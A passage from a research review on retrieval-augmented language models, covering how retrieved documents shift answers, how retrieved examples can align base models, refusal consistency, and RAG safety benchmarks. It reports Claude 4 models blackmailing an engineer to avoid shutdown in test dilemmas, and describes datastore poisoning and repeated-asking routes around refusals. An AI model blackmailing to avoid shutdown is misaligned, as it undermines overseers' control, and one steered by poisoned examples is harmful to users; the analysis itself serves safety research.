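The low error rates in the first two rows may be misleading, because many test sentences seem to have been among the person's own stored ratings. Zhu and colleagues do not mention removing such copies. Nearly everyone had 40 stored ratings, so a random sample of 4, 16 or 32 would include any given rating 10%, 40% or 80% of the time. If the model were wrong 60% of the time without a copy and never wrong with one, its error rates would be 54%, 36% and 12%, almost exactly the measured ones. If the test sentences were stored, the experiment overstates how well a person's own ratings predict their views on new sentences. It would still be a clear case of posterior drift, since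 the datastore would contain other people's ratings of the same sentence.

### Is a language model like a voter?

The theorem covers tasks with two possible answers, and the sentiment test had five. The theorem also makes a larger assumption, that a language model behaves like a nearest-neighbour voter. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check of this assumption in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They had Mistral-7B sort sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy categories, and reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12. The prompt included written definitions of the categories. Adding retrieved examples raised the F1 score from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on the reports. A simple vote among the same examples, with no language model, achieved 75% and 93% of these gains. Random examples lowered the score in every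 comparison.

Mishra and colleagues then created posterior drift deliberately by swapping two labels in the retrieved examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", while leaving the definitions in the prompt unchanged. Mistral's score on the violence reports fell to 0.455, below its score with no examples, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.806 to 0.430. Removing the definitions as well changed either model's score by at most 0.048. Stating the right rule in the prompt therefore did little to counteract examples that contradicted it, although newer models may follow written rules more closely.

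Voting is a fair description of these classification tasks, but it leaves out anything a model takes from the wording of the examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every example correct. Accuracy could still fall substantially on sentiment, logic and maths problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. Voting also describes translation poorly, because the output is a new sentence that can combine parts of several examples.

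### When later examples are noisier

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, had already studied retrieval without posterior drift. In their theory, the task is to predict a number that depends linearly on the input. The stored examples follow the same rule as the user's input, but their answers contain random errors. A single simplified attention layer stands in for the language model.

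The first version of the theory assumes that all retrieved examples are equally noisy. The error caused by noise then falls as 1/n, but the total error stops falling at a certain level because the layer learned from examples spread over all possible inputs, while retrieved examples cluster around one. The layer effectively counts the same evidence many times. If every example were identical to the input, the layer's prediction would be too large by a factor of roughly the number of input dimensions. There is therefore a best number of retrieved examples, and it is lower when they are noisier.

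In the second version, examples are noisier the further they are from the input. If the noise grows quickly enough with distance, adding examples eventually makes the error grow without limit.

The two theories disagree about covariate shift. It only slows learning for Zhu and colleagues' voter, because a voter can average examples that lie close together. But for Guo and colleagues' attention layer, the clustering that retrieval creates keeps the error from falling below a certain level, even when every stored answer follows the right rule. Real language models are neither simple voters nor single linear layers, so theory alone can't settle which account is closer to how they behave.

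Guo and colleagues also tested ATLAS and RAVEN, two older models built for retrieval, on the question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Retrieved examples worked better than random ones at every prompt size they tried. But when the examples came from the benchmarks' training questions, accuracy rose with the first 10 to 20 and then dropped. With Wikipedia passages, it rose more slowly but kept rising up to 40. Their explanation is that a small collection soon runs out of relevant examples, while Wikipedia has enough text on most subjects to supply more. This could also partly explain why some translation models stopped improving, or got worse, as their prompts grew.

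### Irrelevant documents

A retriever always returns its closest matches, even if nothing in the datastore is useful. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how unhelpful documents affect reasoning models on 11 benchmarks. In one condition they added a random document to each question, and in another they added a text written by a language model to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows average scores.

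| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 50.2 |

The look-alike texts lowered scores more, and they are closer to what a similarity search returns when it fails. The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the worst results. The effect varied widely between tasks: look-alikes lowered Gemini's score only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents.

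These models date from 2025, but a newer base model had the same problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on that model, describes a test that paired factual questions with related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents lowered accuracy by 30–40% relative to the same prompt without them. Training the model on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%, so developers can prevent much of it.

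It is not obvious why a model can't simply ignore irrelevant text. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five small open models. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured the logit of "Berlin", which is its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Here is how it changed when they put another sentence in front:

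| Added sentence | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps by acting as a demonstration, although it contains nothing about Germany. The longer sentence about computers does almost as much harm as the false one. If the score for "Berlin" drops by 2.3 and a rival answer's score stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" over that rival fall to a tenth of their previous value.

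Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to a few attention heads. When the input includes irrelevant text, these heads shift some of their attention from the question to that text. They add less to the score of the right answer and more to the scores of words from the irrelevant text. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and preserved most of the benefit of helpful documents.

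### Documents that support a different answer

An accurate document can still give the wrong answer to the user's question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such documents affect models, using 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on a given date. For each question, one passage gave a true figure for a different date, place or entity, and a second passage falsely gave that same figure for the one in the question. The test used six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without a passage.

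The true but inapplicable passages led the models to switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false ones did so in 75.4%. When the prompt also included a passage with the correct answer, these rates fell to 0.9% and 21.0%. For the false passages, the rate depended heavily on the order of the two passages. It was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did.

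The errors arose partly because the models did not notice the mismatch. When asked directly, they recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable passages as such, and they still chose the wrong answer for 20.3% of the questions where they did. Telling them to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors, mainly because they declined to answer more often. It also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present.

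This test was easy in some ways, since every passage stated its date, place or subject. The shop's old answers might not mention which returns policy was in force, and then even a careful reader could not tell that they were out of date.

The newest models are more resistant to false documents, but far from immune. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. They then counted how often a system adopted that answer to a question it had got right without documents. One instruction told the system to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and the other allowed it to rely on its own knowledge. These are the rates for trivia questions:

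| Systems | Told to trust the documents | Free to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| All seven models reached through APIs | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The search agents were the easiest to mislead, perhaps because their training had rewarded them for relying on what they find. The instruction made a large difference for every group. Telling a system to trust its documents could still be worthwhile if it corrected enough mistakes, but a separate check of two small models on only 500 questions showed no clear increase in corrections.

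Retrieved documents can also contradict one another without any of them being false. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a 2025 paper on search-based systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 78.4% of questions when the sources agreed, but to only 36.2% when they expressed conflicting opinions. A multi-step method raised the second figure to 73.3%. An archive written by many people is likely to contain such disagreements, and similarity search cannot determine whose opinion the user wants.

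## Can retrieval steer how a model behaves?

If a stray document can change a model's answer, a well-chosen one might improve it. Developers normally shape a model's behavior in advance through alignment training, which fine-tunes a base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They could instead store examples of the behavior they want and retrieve the relevant ones for each request.

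### Turning a base model into an assistant

Han (2023) ran what seems to be the first direct test of this idea in *In-Context Alignment*, using the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often list similar questions together.

Han's datastore held 9,716 requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. For each new request, the system did the following:

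1. Embed the request and rank the stored requests by similarity.
2. Take the closest ones, skipping any example longer than 500 tokens, until the next would bring the total above 3,000 tokens. This gave 9.4 examples on average.
3. Put them in the prompt with the closest match last, each as a question followed by an example answer.
4. Add the new request and let the base model write the answer.

The test had 300 requests for things like creative writing and brainstorming, with five answers to each. GPT-4 compared every answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 picked the tested model's answer.

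| Model | Examples in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, base | None | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 10.8 random | 62.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 78.4% |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 88.5% |
| Llama-2 13B, chat version | None | 84.1% |
| Llama-1 13B, base | 3.2 retrieved | 36.7% |
| Guanaco 13B (Llama-1, fine-tuned) | None | 76.9% |

Nine retrieved examples brought the base model close to the chat version, which Meta had trained on an estimated three million examples and human preferences. But random examples produced more than three quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement came from showing the model what an assistant's answer looks like. Choosing examples that resembled the request added the last 15.5 points. Current chat models already answer like assistants, so they have far less to gain from such examples.

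Han also describes the result as slightly better than Guanaco's, which came from fine-tuning on about 9,000 Open Assistant conversations. That comparison gives retrieval an advantage, because Guanaco started from the older Llama-1. When both methods used Llama-1, fine-tuning had a win rate of 76.9% and retrieval had 36.7%, although Llama-1's shorter context window left room for just three examples.

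The model did not need a stored example of the exact task. When Han asked for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, the closest requests in the datastore were about poems or elements, but none combined the two. The 13-billion-parameter model still wrote a rhyming poem about the elements in at least one of four attempts.

### The request for a roast

In Han's other published example, the user asks the model for a brutal, insulting "roast" with swearing. Han generated four replies with each size of Llama-2 and published one refusal and one failure from each. The larger model's refusal began "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", while its other published reply was obscene abuse.

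The five closest stored requests help to explain this. GPT-3.5-turbo had refused two of them and answered the other three:

| Stored request | Stored response |
|---|---|
| Tell a dirty joke | Refusal |
| List the materials and steps for cursing someone | Refusal |
| Pretend to be a cat and only meow | Normal answer |
| Suggest species for a super-powered character | Normal answer |
| Act as a Linux terminal | Normal answer |

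Han conjectures that the model's replies were inconsistent because its examples included both refusals and normal answers, and that a larger datastore with more finely differentiated examples might fix this. The explanation is plausible but untested. Han doesn't report how many of the four replies were refusals, or how often the model refused without examples. Any model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes refuse and sometimes comply if both are reasonably probable. A better test would remove the three normal answers from the prompt and count refusals over many attempts.

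Like the roast request, all three requests with normal answers contain "I want". The retriever seems to have matched the request's phrasing rather than what made it objectionable. This problem can arise whenever examples of behavior are retrieved by similarity. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are almost the same sentence, but a developer may want very different responses to them. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, this task has low smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input can reverse the right answer. A datastore would need many examples on both sides of each such distinction.

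Occasional failures also matter more for refusals than for most tasks, because a user who is refused can ask again. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer.

Han, like Llama-2's developers, treats refusal as the right response to the request for a roast. A comedy service might want the model to comply instead, and could use retrieval to get that behavior by storing different examples.

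### The same three examples for everyone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that a base model can do better with a few carefully written, fixed examples. To measure how much alignment training alters a model, they first had the chat version of Llama-2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base version ranked each token of those answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

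Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly teaches style, and that the knowledge comes from pre-training. This fits the finding from translation that examples mostly convey style. But counting the tokens that alignment changes is a poor way to measure how much each one matters. A refusal and a harmful answer can diverge at the first word, so a small share of changed tokens could include the ones that determine what the model does.

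The URIAL method puts the same three questions and answers before every request, along with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The answers are friendly and well organised, and usually contain a numbered list. One question is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer offers sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to handle the theft, rather than just refusing.

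For comparison, Lin and colleagues also retrieved similar examples from 800,000 stored pairs. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the scores for Llama-2 7B on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column averages the scores for six qualities, including the two shown.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
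| No examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Fixed examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Retrieval nearly matched URIAL on helpfulness but was far behind on safety, where it did little better than using no examples. This is weak evidence against using retrieval to control a model's behavior, because URIAL had written instructions and an example of how to handle a harmful request, and the retrieval system had neither. Its 800,000 pairs came from general instruction data, which may contain few good responses to harmful requests. When neither method had these advantages, retrieved examples beat fixed ones on both measures. A fair test, which Lin and colleagues did not run, would retrieve from thousands of answers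 written in URIAL's style, including many refusals.

Going from three examples to eight raised URIAL's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered its helpfulness. One of the five added examples was about safety and the others covered subjects such as mathematics and poetry, so the second safety example may well explain the rise. A retrieval system could in principle avoid this trade-off by retrieving safety examples only for requests that need them, but it would first have to recognise those requests.

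Fixed examples also require less computation. The system can process URIAL's 1,011-token prompt once and reuse the result for every user, whereas retrieved examples are different each time.

### Where examples fall behind fine-tuning

URIAL's best results did not hold up in a wider test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The table compares base models using URIAL with versions their developers fine-tuned.

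| Model | Question, URIAL | Question, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first question only for Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. It lost on every follow-up, and by four points for GPT-4. Each of its examples contains a single question and answer, so none shows how to continue a conversation. Adding a second exchange to each example raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44. The fine-tuned version still scored much higher, at 7.73, but the gain suggests that some of URIAL's weakness comes from what its examples cover.

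Scores on the first question stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, whereas in translation Gemini was still improving slightly at 1,000. Adding one carefully chosen example raised Llama-3.1 8B's score about as high as any number of random examples could. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the one that gave the best score, which raised the model from 6.95 to 7.61. Part of that gain may be specific to MT-Bench, since they chose the example by its effect on that benchmark.

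For single questions, fine-tuning on the same few examples had no clear advantage over putting them in the prompt. With Llama-3.1 8B, 3 to 30 examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was better throughout, even though each of its examples also had only one question. The model seems to have learned something from fine-tuning that carried over to conversations, but to have copied the form of the examples when they were in its prompt.

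For open-ended requests, the stored answers also have to be right, although Min and colleagues had found that random labels hardly affected classification. Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six correct examples, 6.25 with none, and 2.13 when each question was paired with another question's answer. A datastore with badly matched answers could therefore be much worse than no datastore.

Zhao and colleagues also show that gains credited to the examples sometimes come from the settings used to choose tokens. Another version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL when the program always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. Han's program picked tokens more randomly, so the 11.4% win rate without examples might have been higher with different settings.

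These experiments used fixed or random examples rather than examples retrieved for each request, so they don't show how much worse Han's method would perform than fine-tuning. They also measured general helpfulness, and Zhao and colleagues leave safety to later work.

### The first words of the response

If examples teach a style of answering, they should matter most at the start of the response, where the style is set. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* by comparing Llama-2 7B's next-token probabilities with and without examples at every position in 100 conversations. The differences were large at the marker between the request and the response and at the first tokens of the response, and small afterwards. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern between base and chat models, so prompting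 and alignment training both seem to act mainly on the start of the response.

Liu and colleagues used this to save computation. Their method, PICA, keeps the examples in the prompt for the first ten tokens of the response and saves the model's internal vectors at the marker. These vectors seem to hold a compressed version of what the examples convey. PICA then removes the examples and inserts the saved vectors as the model writes the rest. In one case this made generation 5.45 times faster than keeping the examples, and the method also outperformed ordinary prompting. They chose which layers to alter using scores on one of their two test benchmarks, so the result on that benchmark may be inflated.

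A small effect on the opening can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose a response begins with an apology with probability a. If it does, the model refuses 98% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. Then

p(refusal) = 0.98a + 0.05(1 − a)

If the examples raise a from 0.1 to 0.9, the refusal rate rises from 14% to 89%, even though the examples have no influence after the first word. The published replies to the roast request differ in this way from the start.

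The drawback is that a model may make a bad decision late in a task. An AI agent asked to tidy a company's files might discover halfway through that it can read private email. The examples retrieved for the original request would be about tidying files, and their influence on the model may have faded by then. A system could search again before each action, using the current situation as the query, much as the leaflet translator searches again within a sentence. None of the experiments above tested tasks with several steps, so this is an inference from short conversations.

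### Training on documents about conduct

Alignment training can fail in situations it didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with one such failure. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas had the model acting on its own with software tools. Without relevant training, the model fell back on patterns from its pre-training data, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

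Researchers tried several sets of documents with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
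| The same kind of data, nearly three times as much | about 1% |
| Chats in which users ask for advice on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in very similar cases had only a modest effect, but adding the reasons for the action had a large effect. The advice chats worked as well as the best set of similar dilemmas, with about 1/28 of the text. They also generalised better, as the model trained on them did best on an overall measure of misaligned behaviour, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

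Training on documents without demonstrations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

These results are about training, and documents may work differently in a prompt. If the results carry over, they suggest that a retriever could pick the wrong documents. A similarity search would rank the dilemmas most like the one the model faces first, and the advice chats much lower, because in those chats a user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments. But the advice chats were the best training data in the experiment. A retriever trained to find documents that improve conduct, as LLM-R learned to find examples that raise the probability of the right answer, might do better than one based on similarity.

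A system that retrieves past dilemmas could do very well on a test made of similar dilemmas and still misbehave elsewhere, as happened with training on dilemmas like those in the test.

However, training is not a dependable alternative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have in many cases affected only a narrow range of situations. Retrieval might help fill the gaps, since a developer can add an example as soon as a new failure is discovered. But each example would only help in situations that the retriever matches to it.

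### Rules and precedents

A datastore could also hold rules, or past decisions with the reasons for them. For a question about painkillers, the system might retrieve the operator's rule on medical doses and an earlier case in which a reviewer approved an answer. The prompt would then include the kind of explanation that mattered in Kutasov and colleagues' training data, and a short rule takes up less space than nine conversations.

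Evidence that written rules work in a prompt is mixed. Lin and colleagues raised Llama-2 70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.88 with a version of their URIAL prompt that contained written instructions and a single example about renewable energy. The example had nothing to do with safety, so the instructions probably caused much of the improvement, though the example's polite style may have been enough to make the model act like a responsible assistant. Zhao and colleagues found that removing URIAL's instructions hardly changed Mistral's score on MT-Bench, but that benchmark measures helpfulness, not safety.

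Rules seem to have the least effect when examples in the same prompt contradict them. In Mishra and colleagues' classification tests, correct definitions in the prompt did little to counteract retrieved examples with swapped labels. A developer who changes a rule would therefore have to find and correct every stored decision that followed the old rule. Otherwise, the system might retrieve the new rule along with several examples that break it.

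Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing retrieved rules when they produced their advice chats. They divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write requests for advice and draft answers. Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in its prompt. When they left out this last step, the model trained on the answers misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. So a model can write much better examples of good conduct when it revises them with the relevant rule in its prompt, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of revising.

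A live system could likewise draft an answer, retrieve the rule that applies and revise the draft before the user sees it, but it would have to find the right rule itself. Kutasov and colleagues appear to have written their requests with particular sections in mind, and so already knew which section applied. A search could fail on the requests that matter most, because a user with bad intentions has good reason to avoid the words in the rule.

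### Traits that no single document shows

Some traits may not be visible in any one document. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. They report that removing the fine-tuning examples that show a trait often works surprisingly badly as a remedy.

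They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the fine-tuning responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the data carry the traits. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the same difficulty in *GhostBusters*. A language model can often identify the responsible documents when the behaviour is obvious in them, but this is much harder when the signal is faint and spread over a whole dataset.

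Neither study involved retrieval, but a rough calculation shows why a few documents might not convey such a trait. If each document in a collection multiplied the odds of the trait by 1.001, training on 10,000 of them would multiply the odds by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Nine documents in a prompt would multiply them by 1.009, which is too little to notice. Real models don't combine evidence this simply, and a document in the prompt may well have far more influence than one among thousands in training. Still, qualities such as honesty or good judgement could depend on many small effects adding up, and a handful of similar documents might convey only their outward signs. The same reasoning applies to test-time training on 50 neighbours.

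By the same calculation, if a datastore's responses came from a model with a hidden bad trait, retrieving nine of them might pass on less of the trait than fine-tuning on all of them. This would need to be tested before anyone relied on it, especially because reading the documents would not reveal the trait.

In training, replacing responses with ones from a different teacher worked, while deleting examples did not. If the same holds for datastores, an operator who finds a pattern of bad conduct may do better to add good responses to the same requests than to remove the bad ones.

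### Control of the datastore

Han argues that retrieved examples make alignment more transparent, because a developer can read the few that were active for any reply. In the roast example, reading five stored requests suggested a cause for the erratic refusals, which the developer could check by removing some of them and running the request again. By contrast, Engels and Nanda could not find the data responsible for a fine-tuned model's behavior, even after a long investigation.

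However, a list of documents shows only what went into the prompt, not how the model used it. Lindsey reports that newer models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so it may be harder to tell from their output why they acted as they did.

Retrieval also makes a model's behavior quick to change and easy to vary. Han points out that one set of weights can serve users with different requirements, even in the same batch of requests, with each request drawing on its own examples. Fine-tuned versions would each need their own weights in memory. However, retrieval adds text that the model must process with every request. At Han's limit of 3,000 tokens per request, 1,000 requests add up to 3 million tokens, the size of the entire set of advice chats that Kutasov and colleagues trained on. Processing a token in a prompt takes less computation than training on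 it, but a popular service handles 1,000 requests very quickly.

Anyone who can edit the datastore can change the model's behavior as easily as the developer can. If someone had deleted the two refusals from Han's datastore, the five closest matches to the roast request would all have been examples of compliance. An attacker could also add examples of compliance with requests worded like the ones they intend to make. The weights would not change, and tests that never retrieve the added examples would not detect them. The risk is greatest if a system saves its own conversations as future examples, because then every user can write to the datastore.

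Retrieval can also unintentionally give a third party control over how a model behaves. Han's stored responses came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so the experiment copied OpenAI's line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, including any mistakes in it.

An operator can reduce these risks by keeping examples of conduct in a separate datastore that only reviewers can edit. The most important rules could stay in a fixed prompt like URIAL's, which applies even when the search finds nothing relevant, while retrieved examples could cover the details of particular cases. Han tested only retrieved examples, and Lin and colleagues compared retrieved examples with fixed ones but did not combine them. Both studies used base models, so their results don't show whether retrieval can improve the conduct of models that already have alignment training, which are the kind most people use.

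## Does retrieval make a model's dispositions less consistent?

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing one kind of request. Han's model sometimes refused the roast request and sometimes complied, perhaps because its retrieved examples were mixed. Retrieval can also make behavior vary between requests, because different inputs retrieve different documents. A model with the same weights may respond differently to two people who want the same thing but word it differently.

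### Consistent in what sense?

A disposition can be consistent across rewordings, so a model that refuses a request also refuses a paraphrase of it. It can be consistent across subjects, so a model that admits uncertainty about medicine also admits it about law. It can also be consistent over time, so a request gets the same treatment next month as today. A frozen model without retrieval is consistent over time by default, apart from randomness in sampling tokens. With retrieval, adding or deleting a document can change the response to any request that the document matches.

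A simple measure is the spread of the refusal rates. If the system refuses rewording i in a share rᵢ of attempts, and the average over m rewordings is r̄, the spread is the standard deviation

s = √[ (1/m) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Suppose three of five rewordings of a harmful request retrieve a stored refusal, and the model then refuses 90% of the time. The other two retrieve no refusal, and the model refuses 30% of the time. The average refusal rate is 66%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points across rewordings. Another system might refuse every rewording 66% of the time, for the same average and a standard deviation of 0. Despite the equal averages, someone who finds one of the two weak rewordings gets a harmful answer in 70% of attempts with the first system, compared with 34% with the second.

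Estimating the spread takes many attempts per rewording. The measured rates of the perfectly consistent system would vary by chance by about 15 points with ten attempts per rewording, and by about 5 with 100. The same formula works for subjects or for successive versions of the datastore, with rᵢ as the refusal rate for each.

Averages do hide such differences in practice. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports how often models refused to recommend local services. In one condition, they refused 31% of requests about doctors and 40% of those about nursing homes. These averages combine different wordings of the request. The models never refused a wording that asked for a list, but they refused wordings framed around advice or trust 64–84% of the time.

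Wording mattered less in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tested models' preferences between countries on various traits. Changing the deployment context, meaning the setting in which the model is used, produced a significant shift in 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in only 10%. The text around a request can therefore matter more than the request's wording, and in a retrieval system much of that text is retrieved documents.

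### An experiment to isolate the effect

If a system with retrieval treats two rewordings differently, the cause could be the words or the documents. Separating them would take four conditions, all with the same rewordings and with document sets of similar length:

| Condition | Documents in the prompt | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | The spread caused by wording alone |
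| Fixed documents | The same ones for every rewording | Whether documents change the spread even when they don't vary |
| Retrieved documents | Each rewording's own matches | The spread that users would meet |
| Swapped documents | The matches of a different rewording | Whether the behaviour follows the documents or the words |

In the invented example, the tester would pair a weak rewording with the documents retrieved for a strong one. If the refusal rate rose from 30% to 90%, the documents would explain the difference between the two rewordings, and if it stayed at 30%, the wording would explain it. Testing all five rewordings with all five sets of documents would show how much the wording and the documents each contribute.

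No published study appears to have directly measured how much retrieval adds to the spread in refusal or any other disposition.

The nearest design is in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which is about the content of answers. In one example, a system gives different instructions for "How do I close my savings account?" and a paraphrase of it. The paper measures the consistency of the retriever, of the model when the documents are fixed, and of the whole system. For the retriever, it uses Jaccard overlap, which is the number of documents two searches share divided by the number of distinct documents they return together. If two searches each return five documents and share three, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

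Overlap between the retrieved documents would be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Two searches could return entirely different documents that all show refusals, and the model might act the same way both times. Searches could also differ in just one document, and if that document is the only refusal, the model might act differently.

### Harmless documents and harmful requests

There is much better evidence that a model's willingness to refuse depends on the documents in its prompt. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without documents. They used BM25 to retrieve the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and a safety classifier to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the models, with separate figures for retrieved sets that contained unsafe material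 and those that didn't.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents did the most harm per question, but they were rare. About 95% of the retrieved document sets were safe, and these accounted for more than four fifths of Llama-3 8B's unsafe responses. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In other cases it added its own knowledge, although it had been instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers summarising sources, so the model's tendency to refuse doesn't carry over to that task.

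Gemma's low rates are misleading because they seem to reflect poor use of the documents rather than caution about harm. It also declined to answer 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

Retrieval also changed which subjects were risky. Llama-3 8B gave unsafe responses in 7 of 16 categories of harm without documents and in all 16 with them. Part of this increase is expected because the model gave more unsafe responses overall. Its unsafe response rate was 0.3% without documents, or about 17 responses, which is too few to cover 16 categories reliably. With documents the rate was 9.2%, or more than 500 responses. The same documents also changed the pattern of risk differently in different models, which is a stronger sign of inconsistency across subjects.

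The documents may not explain the whole increase, because the prompts with and without them also had different instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the documents more systematically in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models the same 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often the model answered the harmful question correctly, which is a rough sign that it complied.

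| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

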